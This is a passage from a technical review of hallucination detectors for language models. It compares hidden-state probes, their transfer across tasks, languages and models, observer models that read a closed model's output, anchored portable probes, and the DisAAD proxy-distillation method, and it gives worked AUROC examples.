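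Models make far more errors in these business descriptions than in the other tasks. In the test set, 82% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of its answers to questions and 34% of its summaries. The group therefore tried a rule that labels every business description a hallucination and everything else correct. Its AUROC was 0.712, close to the semantic entropy probe (0.714) and above SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (0.704). The best detector was ReDeEP, which compares how much a model draws on the supplied text and on its own stored knowledge. Its two versions scored 0.733 and 0.746.

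A probe could easily learn this rule, since a linear probe that the group trained to recognise prompts containing a structured record was right every time. Scoring each task separately removes the benefit of recognising the task, and ReDeEP's score then fell from 0.733 to 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on descriptions. The drop isn't always this large. A probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) scored 0.894 on the pooled RAGTruth data and averaged 0.859 across the separate tasks.

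An invented example shows how pooling raises the score. Suppose a travel company's assistant writes 500 hotel descriptions from database records and answers 500 customer questions, hallucinating in 400 of the descriptions and 100 of the answers. A probe that recognises only the database format gives every description a high hallucination score and every answer a low one.

AUROC compares each of the 500 hallucinations with each of the 500 correct outputs, which makes 250,000 pairs. The probe correctly ranks the 160,000 pairs that contain a hallucinated description and a correct answer, and wrongly ranks the 10,000 that contain a hallucinated answer and a correct description. The other 80,000 pairs compare outputs from the same task and are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000, or 0.80, although the probe doesn't separate correct descriptions from hallucinated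 ones. If the company then improves its descriptions so that only 100 contain errors, the same probe's AUROC falls to 0.50.

### What happened on a new dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues next trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, with its passages supplied. In this test, they used Llama-3-70B to judge the answers against reference answers. The detectors were SAPLMA, ReDeEP, a logistic regression, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active. The table gives AUROC on SQuAD.

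| Detector | Llama-2-7B, trained on SQuAD | Llama-2-7B, trained on RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B, trained on SQuAD | Llama-3-8B, trained on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.700 | 0.504 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.669 | 0.498 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.668 | 0.485 | – | – |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 | – | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Nearly all the transferred detectors performed close to chance, and results were similar when training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth. ReDeEP did poorly on SQuAD regardless of which dataset was used to tune its settings, so its low score there doesn't show a loss from transfer. Transfer did lower its score on a third dataset, Dolly, where it scored 0.622 for Llama-3-8B with settings tuned on Dolly but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

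The group concludes that detectors learn cues specific to a task or dataset. The evidence for some failure is strong, but the table probably exaggerates how much information the probes lost. For the first three detectors, the published AUROC usually matches the average of the share of hallucinations flagged and the share of correct answers cleared. This happens when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. On RAGTruth questions, for example, the sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged 79% of hallucinations and cleared 63% of correct answers, and its published AUROC is 0.711.

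A detector that flags everything gets an AUROC of 0.5 by this method, even if its scores still rank the answers well. Part of the collapse may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which an operator could reset. SAPLMA's figures, however, seem to use graded scores, because in one test it flagged every answer and still had an AUROC of 0.593. Its AUROC of 0.552 on SQuAD is the best evidence in the study that the ranking itself fails.

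The tests between RAGTruth's tasks provide weaker evidence about transfer. SAPLMA averaged 0.55 when trained on one task and tested on another, but only 0.56 when trained and tested on the same task, so its score had almost no room to fall. The group also reused the layers and settings that had worked best on the pooled data, where recognising the task helps. Choosing a layer by its score on a held-out task might have improved transfer.

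### Why a good direction can fail elsewhere

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a geometric explanation. For three models and three datasets of ready-made correct and hallucinated answers, they subtracted the average hidden state for correct answers from the average for hallucinated ones. A detector that used only the resulting direction, δ, had an average AUROC of 0.834. After they removed δ from the hidden states, a probe scored 0.499. The directions for different datasets were roughly perpendicular.

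A linear probe with weights w separates the two groups' average scores by w · δ, where δ is the difference between the groups' average inputs. If w points along one dataset's δ and a new dataset's δ is perpendicular to it, both groups in the new dataset get the same average score. When scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lee and colleagues measured d between 1.2 and 1.6, and a d of 1.4 gives an AUROC of 0.84. If δ rotates 60 degrees away from w and the spread stays the same, d halves to 0.7 and AUROC drops to 0.69. At 90 degrees, AUROC is 0.50.

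These datasets pair prepared answers rather than the model's own, so the angles may differ in live use. The angles are consistent with a result from *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, where detectors trained on two question-answering datasets did not transfer reliably to a third. The paper attributes this to differences in answer format and type of error.

### Arabic and English

A deployed detector may also face a new language. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and kept 772 questions that worked in both languages. They also used HalluScore, a set of 827 Arabic questions that adds subjects such as Arab culture and religion. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference, so the labels measure factuality. In a sample of 180, a human annotator agreed with 91% of the labels.

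The detector was a small neural network that took in token probabilities and measures of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer. The table gives AUROC for the six models. Arrows point from the training set to the test set, and "English" and "Arabic" mean the two versions of TruthfulQA.

| Model | English → English | Arabic → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | HalluScore → HalluScore | Arabic → HalluScore |
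|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.636 | 0.545 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.439 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.657 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.570 | 0.718 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.691 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.573 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.865 |

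Only Phi-4-mini's signals transferred almost fully in both directions between English and Arabic. Aya's and Qwen's transferred well from English to Arabic, but Aya's score fell by 26 points in the other direction. The detectors for ALLaM and SILMA, the two models built mainly for Arabic, did little better than guessing at best. On average across all six models, changing the language lowered scores by 12 to 13 points.

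Alansari and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between the features from English and Arabic answers. These features occupy similar regions in Phi-4-mini and Aya but are more separate in the Arabic-focused models. Aya still has a large loss from Arabic to English, so overlap alone isn't enough for good transfer.

Changing the question set within Arabic did less harm. Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA averaged 0.70 on HalluScore, slightly above the 0.68 of those trained on HalluScore itself. Detectors trained on HalluScore lost seven points when tested on Arabic TruthfulQA. The apparent gains on HalluScore are fragile because the models answered so few of its questions correctly. If 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated, a detector that flagged every answer would get exactly the F1 published for Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's gain, from 0.570 to 0.718, would then depend on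 nine correct answers.

The cross-lingual figures also depend on rescaling the Arabic features, because token probabilities run lower in Arabic. The group did this before testing, using the whole test set. Rescaling needs no labels, but an operator would have to collect a batch of Arabic answers before scoring the first one.

### What white-box access buys

OpenHalDet is the broadest test of whether access to hidden states improves accuracy when a detector's training data match its use. Li and colleagues ran its 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, using the same answers and the same GPT-4o-mini labels throughout. Averaged over all datasets and models, black-box detectors scored 0.640, grey-box detectors 0.660 and white-box detectors 0.664. On Llama-3.2-3B, the grey-box group scored highest.

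The white-box detectors behind these averages differ widely. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the four models for two detectors trained on hidden states, SAPLMA and MIND, and for three methods that need no training. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between an answer and five further samples. Self-evaluation is a version of P(True).

| Task | SelfCheckGPT (black-box) | Perplexity (grey-box) | Self-evaluation (grey-box) | SAPLMA (white-box) | MIND (white-box) |
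|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Answers from retrieved sources | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Science problems | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
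| Multilingual reading | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The trained probes clearly outperform the other methods on tool calls, science problems and question answering. Self-evaluation matches them on mathematics, and no method works well on summaries. The code results are imprecise because one of the two datasets, HumanEval, had only 33 test examples for the model whose sample sizes the paper lists.

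This comparison can't separate the value of hidden states from the value of labels. Every black-box and grey-box method in OpenHalDet works without training, while all but one of the white-box methods require training or fitting. The exception, EigenScore, measures how much hidden states vary across several samples, and it averaged only 0.62. A text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of the probes' lead comes from access, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

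The probes were also trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on answers from the rest, so their scores apply only to familiar data. In a smaller run meant for timing, with at most 100 examples per dataset, SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and perplexity 0.77, which suggests that the probes depend on this training. The test sets were tiny, but perplexity is probably the better starting point for an operator with few labels.

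OpenHalDet trains what it calls a semantic entropy probe on correctness labels, so the probe is an accuracy probe and its results don't show how well entropy labels work. Li and colleagues also use the test set to choose the direction of each score. This inflates the scores of weak methods, because a detector that ranks answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45, would be reported as 0.55.

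### Why published results disagree

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that all 22 methods it tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.43 and 0.57, whereas SAPLMA scored 0.75 in OpenHalDet and the probe in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.859. *PARALLAX* used only 500 human-labelled answers, about 100 of them for testing, while OpenHalDet generated new answers and had GPT-4o-mini label them. Probes can therefore work on RAGTruth, contrary to what *PARALLAX* suggests, but tests that use the same benchmark can differ in difficulty.

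Some benchmarks also leak the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple word-overlap measure had an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model.

Belikova and Rykov put their point that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together into a formula:

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

where d is the detector, B the benchmark, ℓ the benchmark's label and ℓ̂ the detector's output converted to the same unit. The metric μ compares the two, and E averages over the benchmark's examples. In one of their illustrations, a single highlighted phrase scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

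They also distinguish errors that models make naturally from errors that researchers provoke or write themselves. A detector can do well on written errors by learning how the researchers wrote them. They argue that more supervision often raises a detector's scores on familiar data but makes it less portable to other models, domains and definitions of error.

### When detectors transfer well

Most studies that report good transfer changed less between training and testing. In *HACK*, linear probes trained on some prompt styles came within 5% of their usual performance on another style, but the task and the type of error stayed the same. Kossen and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of short factual questions. The move from RAGTruth to SQuAD changed the task mix, the length of the answers and the labelling method at once, so it is unclear which change lowered performance.

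The type of label probably affects transfer too. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, probes trained on entropy labels transferred better than those trained on correctness labels. Dubanowska and colleagues left semantic entropy probes out of their transfer tests, so it is unclear whether this advantage holds when the task changes. *PARALLAX* gives some reason to doubt it, because its version of the semantic entropy probe was near chance on HaluBench, a collection of question-answering tasks, while supervised probes averaged 0.88 there.

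A single label for a whole answer is less informative when the answer is long. RAGTruth answers can run to a paragraph, and the detectors were trained on one label per answer, even if only "free WiFi" was wrong. Obeso and colleagues labelled individual entities in long answers, and their probes held up on medical questions and on text from other models. They also trained on far more varied data than the roughly 600 questions per dataset in *CrossHallu*. No study has varied label detail and data variety separately, so it isn't clear which made the probes more robust. Adding one dataset does not provide enough variety, given the failures in *Prompt Embedding Probes*.

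### What a user can infer about their own traffic

A fixed detector's published score is a rough guide to how it will perform on a user's traffic if the task, language, answer length, definition of error and model are all the same. Rewording the prompts should do little harm. A new set of similar questions may lower the score by several points, and for a new task or language the published score is no evidence that the detector works at all. A score pooled across tasks isn't a guide to any single task, even one in the training data.

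The user therefore needs a labelled sample of their own traffic, scored separately for each task. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, a standard approximation gives an AUROC of 0.70 a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, which is small enough to distinguish the detector from guessing. With 200 of each, the margin shrinks to about 0.05. If a model errs in one answer out of ten, the user would have to check about 500 answers to find 50 hallucinations.

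The same sample can be used to decide how to fix a poor result. If the detector flags nearly everything but still ranks hallucinations above correct answers, a new threshold will fix most of the problem. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, no threshold will help, and the user needs a detector trained on data closer to their own.

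## Reading one model's text with another model's hidden states

Customers of a closed model cannot see its hidden states, but they can use another model's instead. They pass the finished text from the closed model, called the generator, through an open model, called the observer, and train the probe on the observer's hidden states.

### How an observer works

A transformer computes hidden states for any text it processes, whoever wrote it. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a model that rereads its own answer computes the same values as when it wrote it. A different model computes the values it would have had if it had written the same words. The procedure has five steps:

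1. Collect responses from one or more generators and label them.
2. Join the prompt, any source document and the response into one text.
3. Run the observer over this text once, without letting it generate anything, and store its hidden states for the response's tokens.
4. Train a probe to predict the labels from those hidden states.
5. For each new response, repeat steps 2 and 3 and apply the probe.

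Step 3 adds a forward pass that a linear probe on the generator's own hidden states doesn't need. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so an observer with 8 billion weights adds about 11% to the computation of a 70-billion-weight generator. An observer as large as the generator doubles the computation. In *Grounding Probes*, the extra pass still took only 60 to 198 milliseconds per response on an A100 GPU.

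An observer also has to wait for the generator to output each token, and it has no access to the computation that comes before that output.

In return, one detector can serve several generators, including closed ones. Its operator can also add LoRA adapters to the observer freely, because the observer doesn't generate any text.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to detect hallucinations in one model's text from another model's hidden states in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* Llama-2-13B wrote news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, and annotators marked the words that the source did not support. They trained probes on that model's hidden states, then on those of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B reading the same text. Detection did not differ significantly between the three models, but they belong to the same family,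 so this was a weak test of whether the method works across models.

### One probe for six generators

*Grounding Probes* is the fullest study of observers so far. It uses RAGTruth, so it measures faithfulness. The responses come from six generators, including the closed models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the observers are Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The group averaged each observer's hidden states over the response's tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. They compressed the average to 512 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to 15,090 labelled responses. In cross-validation, averaging scored at least 0.10 higher than using only the second-last token's hidden state.

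Compression prevented the probe from memorising its training data. With all 5,120 numbers from the largest observer and default settings, the probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the input to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894. Stronger regularisation without compression worked slightly better.

The four observers' test AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894, so the smallest did nearly as well as the largest. The table breaks down the largest observer's score by generator, with 450 responses per generator. The text classifier is LettuceDetect-large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the same annotations.

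| Generator | Responses with a hallucination | Observer probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.731 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.873 |

The scores for the two closed models are lower and less certain. Only 42 of GPT-4's responses contained a hallucination, so its AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.08. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 was about 0.40 on each closed model, compared with 0.76 on the whole test set, so an operator would have to set a new threshold for a generator that rarely hallucinates.

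The text classifier learned from the same labels as the observer probe but without another model's hidden states, a comparison that OpenHalDet lacked. The observer probe scored 0.030 higher on the pooled test set (confidence interval 0.015 to 0.045). Averaging the two detectors' outputs gave a score of 0.924, so they make partly different mistakes. Someone who already runs a text classifier would gain more from adding the observer probe than from switching to it.

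All six generators also appear in the training data. To test the probe on an unfamiliar generator, the group retrained it with each one left out in turn, keeping the amount of training data the same. Average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004. This test was too easy because RAGTruth gives every prompt to all six generators, so the probe had still been trained on the test prompts with other models' answers. When the group removed those prompts as well, the average fell by 0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to +0.013. A new generator of the same kind should therefore lower AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six generators date from 2023, so the result may not extend to current models, whose errors could look different.

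The group also asked each observer directly whether the response contained anything unsupported. The probability of "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, and the group concludes that the hidden state carries information missing from the verdict. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled examples, while the group tried only one prompt and didn't tune it. Probes trained on question-answering data without source passages scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, about the same as the better direct verdicts. Those probes differed in other ways too, but much of the original probe's advantage probably comes from suitable labels.

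Each probe still works only with the observer model, layer and numerical precision used in training, and accidental mismatches in precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The most important omission is a probe trained and tested the same way on a generator's own hidden states. Without one, the study can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an observer's hidden states instead. The four open generators would allow this comparison.

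*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) had used observers on RAGTruth five months earlier. The group knew of no earlier work that probed a separate model, but both this paper and the test by CH-Wang and colleagues had done so. Singh, Paudel and Roy computed 18 kinds of features, such as how much attention each part of the observer gave to the source, and combined several classifiers. Seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion weights scored between 0.814 and 0.837. Size again mattered little, and Llama-3-3B slightly outscored Llama-3-8B.

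One of the 18 features was the score of a separate hallucination detector, so the results don't come purely from the observers' internals. The published breakdown by generator is also uninformative, because the processed data did not record which model wrote each response. Singh and colleagues instead divided the responses into artificial groups of 377.

Their detectors did worse on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking tasks left out of training. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct responses cleared) was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck, a text-only checker. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sources. They had cut sources to 1,200 characters in training, but those in the new data average about 3,000. As a result, for several features, values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated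 a correct response.

### Checking facts without a source

An observer model can check a summary against the source text in its input, but it must rely on what it learned in training to check a claim about the world.

Obeso and colleagues tested this with entity probes they had trained on web-search labels. For each of five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained a LoRA probe on that model's own long answers, then ran every probe on the answers of all five. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its same-model score.

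Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text. Part of this advantage may come from the probes themselves, since the same LoRA settings add more trainable parameters to a larger model. All the probes also did worse on text from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states true facts that a smaller observer doesn't know, so the observer can't recognise them as correct. The errors of larger models may also be more plausible. Either effect would make it harder for a customer to check a closed model that knows more than any available observer.

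The source of the training text mattered less. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B scored within 0.02 whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B. A team can therefore reuse labelled answers from one generator to build an observer for another without running new web searches.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* tested a different kind of probe on short trivia answers. The method inserts a few vectors, typically three to ten, among the token vectors at the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vectors act like a learned instruction that doesn't have to correspond to words. On TriviaQA, they raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's probe from 0.755 to 0.868, and they clearly helped in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

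The inserted vectors change the hidden states of the tokens after them, so an operator has to compute the scores in a separate pass from the one that generates the answer. An observer needs a separate pass anyway. The main extra computation is training, which took about 85 minutes of GPU time for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems.

In the cross-model test, each detector generally did best on answers from the model whose hidden states it used. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one that used hidden states from Qwen3-32B, the largest model. This also held when Gemma 3 12B was added to the comparison. Someone running a small generator could therefore detect hallucinations better with a large model's hidden states than with the generator's own, but running the answers through the large model would take much more compute.

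These two factuality tests used only open models as generators. The results on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 concern only faithfulness, so they don't show that an open observer model can detect a closed model's factual errors.

### Finding where an error begins

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tackled the harder task of finding the first token of each hallucinated passage. They trained classifiers to label every token as correct, the start of an error or the continuation of one. Tokens that start an error are rare, making up 57 of the 11,914 tokens in the test answers that Mistral-7B wrote for RAGTruth questions.

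Because there were so few positives, the researchers relied on the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0.005 here. The best classifier on Mistral's own hidden states scored 0.221, and the best one on SmolLM2, an observer with only 1.7 billion weights, scored 0.242. Both scores are far above guessing but still low in absolute terms. At the chosen thresholds, the SmolLM2 classifier found about 11 of the 57 starting tokens with 14 false alarms, and the Mistral classifier found about 12 with 17.

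A difference of one token is not evidence that the observer is better. The two simplest classifiers performed better with Mistral's own hidden states, and every result comes from a single training run. The finding is consistent with a small observer matching the generator at this task, but the test is too small to establish that it does.

Scores were higher on answers written by SmolLM2, where starting tokens made up 2.4% of the text. Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, reached 0.471 as an observer, compared with 0.362 for a classifier on SmolLM2's own hidden states. The choice of layers may explain part of this gap. Gupta and Buscaldi selected layers by a rule, but when they tried a random set on SmolLM2, the simplest classifier's F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.44. With the rule, the same classifier scored 0.48 on Gemma 2 and 0.39 on Qwen. Gupta and Buscaldi did not retest the observers with random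 layers.

### Moving the probe to another model

In all these experiments, the probe stays with the model on which it was trained, and only the text comes from elsewhere. Moving a trained probe to a different model is harder because its weights refer to particular positions in the hidden state, and the 17th number in one model has no relation to the 17th in another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes did no better than guessing, even though the two models have hidden states of the same size and the same number of layers.

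Their solution is to describe each example by its angles to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. They run the same 300 or 600 anchors through every model and compute

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

where u comes from the new example and v from an anchor. With 300 anchors, each example becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Each vector joins the hidden states of all layers, so nobody has to work out which layers of two models correspond.

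Angles help because they don't change when a space rotates. Suppose a hidden state is (1, 0) and two anchors are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the hidden state is at 90 and 45 degrees to them. In a second model whose space is rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, the hidden state is (0, 1) and the anchors are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). A probe that used the first coordinate would get 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, but the angles are the same in both. Real models' spaces are not exact rotations of each other, so the method works only to the extent that the models arrange examples similarly.

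The table gives average AUROC for several tasks. "Moved" means the probe was trained on one model and applied unchanged to another, with the source model chosen without labels from the target.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct, after 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Which answer is correct, MMLU with two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
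| Which answer is correct, TruthfulQA with two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a response is unsafe, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |

To measure how much performance remains when the hidden states come from another model, Bakker and Louizos compare how far each score is above 0.5, the score for guessing. For mathematics, this gives (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. Averages for their groups of tasks ranged from 85% to 99%. Only the mathematics task involves predicting whether the model itself will make a mistake, so it is the closest to hallucination detection.

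Moving a probe to another model can also fail completely. On mathematics, probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. On TruthfulQA, probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B were near chance, while a probe trained on that model worked well. In both cases the information was present, but the moved probes could not use it. An operator can't detect such a failure without some labelled examples from the new model.

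Anchors help someone who replaces a model they control, because they only have to run the new model over the anchors, without labels, instead of building a new labelled dataset. A customer of a closed model can't use this method, because computing the angles requires the model's hidden states. Anchors might also let someone who runs an observer model upgrade it without retraining the probe, but Bakker and Louizos did not test faithfulness to a source.

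### Private uncertainty or the observer's knowledge

The success of observers raises the question of what hallucination probes detect. They may detect the generator's private uncertainty, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact, which might not show in the text. Or they may use a model's knowledge of what is true or supported, in which case another knowledgeable model would work as well. If private uncertainty is most of the signal, customers who can't access a closed model's hidden states can't make up for them by using another model's.

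The advantage of large observers favours the knowledge view, since a bigger model encodes more facts but has no better access to the generator's uncertainty. CH-Wang and colleagues' finding that the generator's own hidden states had no significant advantage also favours this view. That finding is expected for faithfulness, because everything needed to check the response is in the text.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested self-knowledge by fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's exam answers were correct. When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Qwen also scored higher on the exam, 83.5% to 78.3%, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than having written the answer.

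They then hid the answers, so that Qwen's greater knowledge would help less. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They conclude that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. These figures are weak evidence for that, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly and a predictor that always expected a correct answer would do equally well. Since neither model improved on that baseline, comparing them can't show whether one had better information.

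Another of their experiments is more useful in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models at once, and it predicted whether an answer was correct better than predictors trained on each model's answers separately, by 0.041 AUROC on average. On answers from Gemma3-27B, a much larger model, the shared predictor reached an AUROC of 0.865 and the dedicated one 0.811. Labelled answers from other models can therefore improve a detector for a given model.

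In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for private uncertainty. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model (the generator) would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model (the observer). On complete test sets, the generator's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. But both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, and this agreement could hide a private signal. Even a probe that perfectly detected whether the observer would answer correctly, and nothing else, would be right about the generator on about 80% of those questions.

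Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own hidden states now did better than probes on the other model's in all nine comparisons between the three main models. The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. There was no such advantage on mathematics problems, perhaps because a problem's difficulty can be read from the hidden states of any model that processes it.

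The private signal is real but small, with an average lead on factual questions of at most 0.034 when a 32-billion-weight model was added as a possible observer. Judging from the published leads, the models' own probes scored only about 0.53 to 0.61 on these questions even at their best layers, barely better than guessing. The test may also exaggerate the lead, because any part of the observer's hidden state that reflects the observer's own chance of success is misleading whenever the two models disagree. This lowers the observer's score.

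Two other results that seem to support private uncertainty have simpler explanations. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, each detector did best on answers from its own model, but it had also trained on answers from that model, so this text was the most familiar to it. *HACK* reports that a probe detected a model's hallucinations less well when it was trained on a dataset not specific to that model. This shows that labels should match the generator's actual mistakes, and people building a detector on an observer model can label those mistakes too.

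The success of anchored probes doesn't settle the question either, because a probe moved from one model to another still uses the hidden states of the model it monitors, and the two models might encode private uncertainty in similar ways.

On present evidence, an observer model can be used to detect most of what a probe on the generator would detect, at least when the observer has about as much factual knowledge as the generator. The case that the generator's hidden states contain information unavailable to the observer is strongest for obscure facts, which the observer is least likely to have learned. Customers of the strongest closed models would also most need help detecting hallucinations about these facts.

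None of these studies trained an observer to predict a generator's semantic entropy, which can be computed from the generator's text alone. This would be a useful next experiment. If an observer can predict how much another model's answers will vary, then estimating that model's uncertainty depends less on access to its hidden states than it seems to.

Fully separating the two explanations would require controlling which facts each model has learned. Researchers could invent 2,000 facts, such as the birth years of fictional people, and fine-tune a generator on half of them. When asked about all 2,000, the generator would recall the half it was trained on and guess the rest. An observer model that had never encountered the facts could score above an AUROC of 0.5 only by using cues in the wording. If a probe on the generator's hidden states scored higher than the observer, the difference would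 come from information private to the generator. The researchers could then fine-tune the observer on all 2,000 facts, and the rise in its score would measure how much knowledge of the facts contributes to detection.

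## A small proxy trained on the answers of a closed model

Cui and colleagues at Tianjin University train a proxy model to imitate the answers of a closed model, the target. They call the method Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation (DisAAD). Unlike an observer probe, the proxy does not need answers labelled as correct or hallucinated.

The idea is based on earlier findings that large models often give plausible wrong answers where smaller ones show uncertainty. A small model trained to answer like GPT-4 might therefore show uncertainty that is not visible in GPT-4's fluent text. The tests compare answers with reference answers, so they measure factuality.

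### Collecting a thousand answers

The training set has about 100 prompts with ten answers each. Half the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and half from the question set on which the group later tests the detector. The group prepares each prompt in four steps:

1. Sample one answer at a temperature near 0 and 14 more at a temperature above 0.5.
2. Discard any of the 14 that are repetitive or very short, for example under 15 words.
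3. Keep the low-temperature answer and the nine others most similar to it.
4. Drop the prompt if fewer than ten answers remain.

Step 3 removes much of the disagreement that semantic entropy measures. Suppose the low-temperature answer names Rome, nine of the others also name Rome and five name Naples. The proxy will probably be trained on ten answers naming Rome and none naming Naples. The group does this deliberately to teach the proxy the target's most typical answers, but the remaining answers contain little information about how uncertain the target was.

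Step 2 may also exclude many trivia questions, because the group's prompts ask for concise answers, which for trivia are often only a few words long.

The paper supports the small training set with a theorem that the distribution of sampled answers to a prompt approaches the target's true distribution as the number of samples grows. The theorem applies to independent samples for a single prompt, so it doesn't show that 100 prompts are enough to predict the target's behaviour on other prompts. The experiments provide better evidence, because AUROC stopped improving after about 50 prompts.

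### Imitation and the discriminator

The proxy in the main experiments is a Llama 3 model with three billion weights, which the group fine-tunes with LoRA. The first part of its loss rewards imitation:

L_task = −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₜ log P(yₜ | xᵢ, y₍<t₎)

Here i runs over the N prompts, j over the M answers to each prompt, and t over the tokens of each answer. The loss falls when the proxy assigns higher probability to the tokens the target generated.

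The second part comes from a discriminator, a classifier built on the small language model GPT-2. It reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the probability D that the target wrote the answer. The proxy's full loss is

L = L_task − λ · mean log D(x, y_proxy)

where λ sets the weight of the second part. If the discriminator gives one of the proxy's answers a 10% chance of coming from the target, the penalty before weighting is 2.30. At 50% it is 0.69. The discriminator has the opposite aim and minimises

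L_D = −mean log D(x, y_target) − mean log(1 − D(x, y_proxy))

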